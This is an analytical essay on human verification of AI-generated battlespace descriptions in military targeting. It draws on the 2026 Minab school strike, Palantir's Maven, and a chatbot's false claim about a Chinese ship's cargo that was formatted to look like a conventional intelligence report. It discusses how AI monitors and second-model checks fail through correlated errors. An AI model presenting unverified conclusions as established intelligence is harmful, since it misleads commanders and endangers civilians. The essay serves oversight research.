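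The military has probably answered some of these questions. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated American responsibility. The third stage, in which DIA analysts typically review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence, hadn't begun by early July. Cohen's sources call this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation by an independent officer was meant to replace the third stage, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have happened at the same time.

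The independent officer sent the findings to Central Command in April. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers could see what the people involved had told investigators. The sources thought this material could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes while they were still ordering strikes. In July, lawmakers demanded the report's release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 20 September the Pentagon still hadn't published it, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months.

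Much of the public information about the decision comes from anonymous officials, who may have reasons to blame somebody else. Intelligence staff look better if commanders ignored their warnings, commanders look better if the software should have caught the problem, and Palantir benefits if its denial is believed. The outdated entry is the most certain part of the story, because the accounts agree on it and the satellite images support it. The claim that some staff expected Maven to flag the problem is much less certain, because it comes from a single investigation and concerns what an unknown number of people believed.

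Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it's unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional step. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If vetters did examine the site, investigators would need to know whether they looked at a recent image or only compared old records.

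Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had withered over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. The skills people need to check automation had apparently begun to disappear from American targeting before the automation arrived, whereas Bainbridge feared that automation itself would erode them.

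### How a fact gets lost, and how often

Case reports are useful for finding where information was lost. In Uruzgan, investigators could find the point in a conversation where the description changed from "child" to "adolescent". In Kabul, they could find the video frame that showed the child. Laboratory averages can't supply this detail, which matters for choosing a remedy. A larger altitude display might have helped Rogers, but a larger display of the Minab entry would not have corrected its label.

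Investigators also know that the building was a school, so they will recognise the analyst's note as the most important document in the archive. In 2019 it was one observation among a great many, and some of the others were presumably wrong. Nobody has published how many such notes the tool held or how often they proved correct. If an army sent all of them to its target developers, they might miss the important ones.

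Case reports can't show how often facts get lost, because investigators mostly study attacks that went wrong. Suppose that an army carries out 1,000 strikes, of which 10 are mistaken, and that commanders had bypassed a warning before 8 of those 10. That looks like strong evidence that bypassing warnings causes mistakes. But it depends on the 990 strikes that nobody investigated, as these two invented armies show:

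| | Mistakes when commanders bypassed a warning | Mistakes in all other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Army A, which bypassed warnings before 792 of its 990 correct strikes | 8 of 800 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Army B, which bypassed warnings before 99 of its 990 correct strikes | 8 of 107 (7.5%) | 2 of 893 (0.2%) |

Strikes with a bypassed warning went wrong no more often than other strikes in Army A, but about 33 times as often in Army B. The investigators' ten reports could still be identical in both armies. To tell which army they were in, the investigators would also need to examine a sample of correct strikes, as well as targets that commanders refused.

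The same gap prevents a comparison between models and people. People supplied the false altitude in 1988, the softened wording in 2010 and the misreading in 2021, but no model could have done their work at the time, so these cases contain no machine errors to compare with the human ones. They do show that human description is not a safe standard for judging models.

An army could try to fill the gap by giving a current model the evidence from old cases and asking it for a description. Famous cases would make a bad test because a model trained on news reports about Flight 655 or the school in Minab may recognise the case and describe what is now publicly known. The army would need cases that never became public, including attacks that turned out to be correct, with the files exactly as they stood before the decision.

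## What access to the underlying data restores

During the war with Iran in 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already airborne when officials looked at the intelligence behind the report and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays the account, which CNN based on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and it combined public information with classified intercepts to reach its conclusion. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into an intelligence report in the standard format, which apparently made it look like conventional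 work.

Access to the underlying data worked here, but the error was fairly easy to check. The report made a definite claim about one ship's cargo, so officials knew what to look up. If the chatbot had overlooked real weapons components, officials would have had no claim to check and probably wouldn't have looked more closely. CNN didn't specify the ship's cargo or destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Nor has anyone reported why the officials looked when they did. Schuler adds that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI output, so the next report might not get the same scrutiny.

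Different forms of access reveal different errors. The ratings below are based mostly on how each form works, because researchers have tested only some of them, and rarely on military targets.

| Form of access | A fact left out | A false statement | Misleading framing | Stale data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full raw feed | Yes, if the sensor recorded it | Yes, if it is visible | Yes | Only if the change is visible | Hours of watching, a fast link and a trained eye |
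| Source links | Rarely | Yes | Often | Yes, if the source has a date | About a minute per link |
| Dates and gaps beside each claim | Only where designers foresaw the gap | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Words and screen space |
| Random sample of omitted material | Common things, but rarely brief ones | Rarely | Partly | Rarely | Seconds per image |
| Second description | If the other model includes it | If the two models differ | Often | If it uses newer data | Time to settle differences |
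| Human analyst working from the data | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the analyst can search other records | Perhaps half an hour per target |

### When people bother to check

Designers often try to prevent blind trust by having a machine explain its answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments on this and concludes that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the machine's answer. It adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like. This is why people who receive explanations rarely achieve complementary performance, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone.

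A model that describes the battlespace could list the crates, the phone and the informant as its reasons for calling the compound a suspected weapons store. That explanation is clear, but it doesn't help the operator find out what was in the crates, whereas a ten-second clip of men unloading them might.

Even when checking is possible, people weigh the effort against the benefit. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with 731 people in five experiments, most of which used mazes. A simulated AI proposed an exit, sometimes wrongly, and some participants also saw its route highlighted. The highlighting made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves, but it reduced their reliance on wrong answers in hard ones, because following a marked route was much quicker than searching for one. Explanations that were hard to read helped less, and people checked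 more when they could earn more money by being right.

These results support giving operators access that makes checking quick. A link to a server holding six hours of video leaves them nearly all the work. But a maze solution is unusually easy to check, because any route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is correct, whereas no clip of the courtyard can prove that a building is empty.

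### Links that nobody opens

In the text about the weapons store, a source link on the sentence about the eleven crates could open the video at 07:12. If the "crates" were rolled mattresses, the operator would probably see that at once. A link on the informant's claim would open a statement three weeks old, and a link on the database entry would show that it rests on the same statement. Source links are therefore good at exposing false statements and can also correct framing. They are almost no help in revealing the presence of the three women, because no sentence mentions them. The operator might notice the women in the background of the 07:12 clip, but only by chance.

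People also rarely follow links. The Pew Research Center examined the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1 percent of visits to pages with such a summary. Operators would probably open sources much more often, because an officer approving a strike has far more reason to check than someone doing an ordinary web search. But the officer also has less time, and participants in the experiment by Price and colleagues asked their assistant fewer questions when they were busy.

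One easy improvement that follows from the maze experiments is to put the picture of the crates inside the description. The operator can then check the description at a glance, without having to decide whether opening a link is worth the trouble.

Links can also point to sources that don't support the claim. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines in 2023 and found that about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentences they were attached to. Only about half of the sentences had full support. Newer systems should do better, but an army would want to measure these rates in its own system before trusting the links.

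### Dates and gaps

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to ask how a system's data were collected and how often they are updated. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from HFES, an association of specialists in how people work with machines, recommends that AI identify the sources of its output and show how reliable the underlying data or sensors are without being asked.

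The beginning of the text about the compound could then look like this:

> The database lists the building as a suspected weapons store, based on one informant's report that is 21 days old. The inside has not been observed. The rear wall is in shade, where the detector is unreliable. The images have not been searched for civilians.

This takes 25 words, about a fifth of the 120 available, so other facts have to be left out. The last item is probably worth the space. Like a blank on the pilots' icing display, it shows the operator that a question is unanswered, so someone can search the images. But a developer has to think of including a "Civilians" heading beforehand, so this form of access can't expose a gap that nobody foresaw.

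The system also has to show the operator when a person or sensor last observed the place, which may differ from when someone last edited or reviewed the database entry. Staff reviewed the entry for the school in Minab several times without correcting it, so a recent review date could have made a ten-year-old observation look current.

There is good evidence that pilots use this kind of information. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter returned to the icing problem with 30 flight instructors and another imperfect aid. Some knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others also saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group judged more accurately when to trust the aid and had fewer stalls. They were also more likely to switch to a different response when their first was wrong. The result would carry over to a model that describes the battlespace only if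 the model's confidence were as informative as the aid's, and that confidence would still cover only the statements the model had made.

### Why the full feed is not enough

The raw feed shows the women, and it shows the crates without the label "weapons store". An operator who had watched it all morning would be hard to mislead about either. But the team in Kabul had about eight hours of live video and still misread it, because they had already been told what sort of car they were watching.

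Video is also the easiest kind of sensor data to read. A radar satellite locates objects partly by the frequency of their echoes, which changes when they move, so a truck driving along a road can appear some way beside it. Tall buildings can also seem to lean towards the satellite. An untrained officer checking the description "one truck on the road" against the image might wrongly conclude that the description is false. Signals data are no easier to interpret than radar images. A record of a phone connecting to a mast doesn't show who was holding the phone, and the area it could have been in may include both the compound and half the town.

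Radio links limit access too. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that elements of Palantir's platform can be automated so that a person approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved and passed on targeting information over a phone or tablet link. Such links can vary in speed, and the times below assume a slow one carrying 64,000 bits a second and ordinary file sizes.

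| What the operator receives | Approximate size | Time over the link |
|---|---|---|
| A 120-word description | 800 bytes | 0.1 seconds |
| One compressed still image | 200 kilobytes | 25 seconds |
| One minute of video | 15 megabytes | 31 minutes |
| Six hours of video | 5.4 gigabytes | Nearly 8 days |

With ten minutes to decide, this operator can't have even one minute of video but could have several stills. The choice of stills then matters as much as the choice of sentences. If the model that writes the description also picks the stills, they will probably illustrate what the text already mentions.

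Secrecy can rule out access. An officer from an allied country may not have clearance to read the intercept behind "a phone linked to the armed group", and the agency that collected it may fear exposing its methods. The agency may be willing to release only the description, but the description could still give the date and type of the source, whether any other source is independent of it, and the name of a cleared person who has read the original. The officer would then be relying on a colleague, which is better than relying on a text that nobody has checked.

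Finally, someone has to be able to interpret the feed, and, as Bainbridge warned, that skill fades without use. Regular practice on recorded footage would slow the loss.

### Five pictures from what the model left out

A system could also show the operator a few items picked at random from everything the description doesn't mention. Because the selection is random, it doesn't repeat the model's bias toward weapons.

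The model describing the compound received 48 cropped images, one per track. Its text about the weapons store mentions a truck, four men and a man on the roof, leaving 42 images unaccounted for. An operator who spends five seconds on each can view all 42 in three and a half minutes, so there is no need to sample at this scale. If three of the images show the women, a random five would include at least one of the women 32 percent of the time, and a random ten 57 percent of the time. A page of small pictures below the text would show the operator every image and be one of the easiest safeguards to add.

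Sampling makes more sense for the video, which nobody has time to watch in full. If women were visible in the courtyard for 40 of the 360 minutes, there is about a 45 percent chance that at least one of five random one-minute clips would show them. The chance of seeing the two figures who ran along the rear wall at 09:20 is little more than 1 percent. Random clips can show what is common in a place, such as signs that families live there, but they usually miss brief events. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether seeing such clips would change operators' decisions.

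### A second model that makes the same mistake

A second model costs almost nothing to run, but comparing its description with the first model's can expose an error only if the two make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across all pairs in a set of 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, on questions with more options, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

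Models from the same company, or built on the same basic design, shared more errors. Buying the second model from a different company should therefore help, but the protection is limited. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. An army that replaces both its models with more accurate ones may therefore get fewer mistakes, but with a larger share common to both models.

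Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and all chose the same wrong answer on one of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but no method of combining the answers could pick it out without someone who knew the law.

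Shared errors make a second model's description a weaker check on the first, but still a useful one, as an example with invented rates shows. Two models each describe 100 sites and each get 10 wrong. They are both wrong about five sites, and they make the same false statement about three of those. An operator who investigates every disagreement would examine 12 sites and miss three of the first model's 10 errors. If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong about only one site on average. If they then made the same false statement a third of the time by chance, the operator would miss an average of one error in every 300 sites. The second model therefore helps the operator catch most of the first model's errors, but the operator still misses nine times as many as if the errors were independent.

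Omissions are worse because two models can misstate a fact in different ways, but if both leave it out, their texts agree. If both models omit the women from five descriptions, the operator misses five errors instead of three.

The questions in these studies didn't involve images or war, so the exact rates won't carry over. The main lesson for an army is to vary the inputs as well as the model. Two models that receive the same 48 images and three records will both miss the aid agency's message about displaced families. A second description from another sensor, with a lower detection threshold and no 30-day limit on reports, could include information the first model never received.

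The two models can also have different instructions, with one arguing that the compound is military and the other that people live there. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in 2024, with people who had to answer questions about a story they couldn't read. Two models that had the story argued for different answers, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Participants were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. This result is encouraging for an operator who can't see the data, but it depended on each question having two known candidate answers and on the quotations coming from a text that both models had in full.

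### An analyst who looks first

A human analyst who goes through the images and records can find all four kinds of error. The analyst can notice the washing, doubt the crates, object to the wording and search for a newer report. Analysts miss things too, particularly when they are looking for something else, but they are likely to miss different things than the model does.

Operators with access to the underlying data lose the advantage it gives them if they start from the model's text. HFES warns that people tend to anchor on an AI's output and then gather information to agree or disagree with it. A second person who reads the same output may add very little. When Linda Skitka and colleagues repeated their flight experiment with crews of two in 2000, the crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automated aid hadn't flagged and to follow its false directives. Training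 about automation bias made people less likely to follow false directives, but no less likely to miss events.

The analyst should therefore write down what is in the data before reading the description. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this order in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. An analyst who has already written "empty building" may likewise reject a model's correct description of people inside it. When the two disagree, both the analyst and the model should re-examine the images, and the analyst's reading should not be assumed correct.

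### What Palantir added after Minab

Before the war, Palantir had a tool for finding civilians near a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration of the tool, Collateral Concern Check, which searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a set distance of a proposed target. The search always includes the No Strike List. The customer chooses the distance, the other data to search and how many times to run the check. A related application can scan photographs, documents and social media posts for signs of civilians, and the user confirms or rejects each finding.

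Nobody has reported whether staff ran such a check on the school in Minab. Its result would have depended on the lists they chose. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) points out that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. A search that included a current public map could therefore have found the school, but one limited to outdated military records might have missed it.

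After the strike, Palantir added functions that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to a person familiar with the work quoted by Bloomberg and cited by Torpey. They also flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed, and have reportedly already caught some anomalies.

These are sensible additions. A program can compare every entry with every newer image or note it can reach, which no staff could do by hand, and such a comparison is meant to find contradictions like the one at Minab. But the only evidence that the functions work is one anonymous remark. There is no public count of anomalies, false alarms or missed problems. The functions also can't compare an entry with a note in a system that isn't connected to theirs, and the 2019 note about the school was in such a system.

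The new functions are machine checks, which don't give the operator access to the underlying data. A program rereads the data and passes on only what it selects, so its omissions can mislead the operator just as the description's can. An operator who sees no flag can't tell whether the program compared the entry with last month's satellite image or had no image to compare. If the program relies on a language model, it may also share errors with the model that wrote the description. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader approves a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake.

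Now that Maven flags some faulty records, more people will rely on it to catch all of them, as some staff reportedly did before Minab. The flagging functions would be safer if operators could open the conflicting records from each flag and, when there was no flag, see a list of what the program had compared.

### Forty-two people

At the war's first-day pace of 1,000 targets, half an hour of human review for each would take 500 hours a day, or about 42 people working 12-hour shifts.

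In half an hour, an operator could look at all 42 unmentioned images of the compound, watch the crates arrive, open the three records, search for older messages and check a public map, though half an hour isn't a tested standard. The operator would probably discover the women and the displaced families but very likely miss the two figures at the rear wall.

Forty-two reviewers are few compared with the staff that targeting used to require. Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, said in March 2026 that work which would normally occupy 2,000 intelligence officers now takes 20, according to The Register as quoted in *Integrated AI*. If that is accurate, adding 42 reviewers would reverse about 2 percent of the reduction in staff. Without them, the 20 officers could spend at most 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, even if they did nothing else for 12 hours. But 42 is more than twice the number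 of people on the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, which Torpey reports had shrunk to fewer than 20 in all.

The review needn't reduce the number of targets approved in a day, but it delays each one. About 21 of the 42 people would be on duty at any time. If 100 targets came in at once, those on duty would need nearly two and a half hours to clear them all. A delay that long could let a mobile missile launcher get away, but it would have done no harm at Minab, where the building had stood in the same place for years.

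At 5,000 targets a day, the same review takes 209 trained image analysts with the right clearances. An army can't hire them when a war starts, so the training budget it sets years earlier determines how much review it can do.

### How many descriptions to audit

A cheaper approach is to check a random selection of descriptions thoroughly and leave the rest. If a share p of all descriptions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error, that figure has to be 0.05 or less:

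n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of descriptions that are wrong | Descriptions to check | Time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 74.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 149.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,497.5 hours |

At a 2 percent error rate, seven people on 12-hour shifts could do the audit in a day. If the rate is 0.1 percent, the audit requires three times as many descriptions as there were targets on the first day of the war. Errors become harder to find as a model improves, so a good model needs a much larger audit than a poor one to establish its accuracy.

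The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, a true error rate of 2 percent looks like 1 percent, and they need to check 299 descriptions instead of 149.

An audit also does little to find errors outside its sample. If 20 of 1,000 descriptions are wrong, a check of 149 finds three errors on average and leaves 17. A commander who stops the strikes at the first error could prevent some strikes based on the remaining 17, but only if someone finishes the audit before the missiles launch. Even if all 149 descriptions are correct, the army can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 2 percent of all the descriptions are wrong. Over the 13,000 targets of the campaign against Iran, that would still allow for as many as 260 wrong descriptions.

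An audit is a good way to measure the model's error rate. The operator with the 300 sites did not know this rate, and so assumed that 90 percent of the "military" descriptions were right when only 75 percent were. A thorough check of 40 of those sites would find about 10 civilian ones instead of the expected four. If the operator's assumption were right, only about one in 200 such checks would find ten or more. The check would have taken 20 hours, and could have shown that the model no longer met the operator's own standard of proof.

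According to Fok and Weld, relying on a machine can be appropriate by outcome, because it happened to be right this time, or by strategy, because it was reasonable to expect it to be right. Opening the sources for one target guards against a bad outcome there, but only a record of many checked cases can show whether relying on the machine is a sound strategy.

Audit results go out of date quickly. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI can fail when conditions differ from those it learned from. For example, a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston may not work in Germany or Russia. An audit from one province may therefore be of little use in the next. HFES recommends retraining operators whenever the software changes, and the audit should be repeated for the same reason. If the Pentagon adopts new models within 30 days of their release, an audit of 2,995 descriptions would have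 to start almost as soon as the previous one ended, though the repeated work would keep reviewers in practice.

### Which targets get the half hour

An army without enough analysts to check every target against the underlying data has to choose which ones to review. It would miss the worst cases if it reviewed only the targets whose descriptions mention civilians or uncertainty, because analysts would have no reason to pick a compound whose description leaves out the women inside.

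The choice of which targets get a full review has to be based on facts that don't come from the model describing them. A map shows whether a target is in a built-up area. The database shows when someone last observed it and how many independent sources support the entry. A planner knows whether the target can move and how large the weapon is. By these criteria, a fixed site that is beside a town and has a ten-year-old database entry would get a full review however confident the model's description was, and a launcher firing from open desert would not.

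If such rules picked out 200 of the 1,000 targets, the reviews would take 100 hours. Auditing a random 149 of the other 800 would add 74.5 hours and show whether the rules were missing something. The reviews and audits together would take 15 people on 12-hour shifts, instead of the 42 needed to review every target. The operator would have to accept that 651 strikes went ahead on descriptions that no analyst had compared with the data.

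David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, doubts that even this would suit a war with China. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that targets there could number in the thousands or tens of thousands a day, and that tools for finding nearby civilians wouldn't apply to an invasion fleet or a commander in a deep bunker. He is probably right about both examples, and rules based on maps would exempt them as well. At 10,000 targets a day, full review would take 417 people, which is hard to imagine in the first week of such a war.

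But those lists would also include infrastructure, some of it in cities. The school in Minab was also on a list of military sites, and it needed checking because the entry was old. According to Torpey, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the school as a military objective. Checking the school required a recent photograph and a look at a public map.
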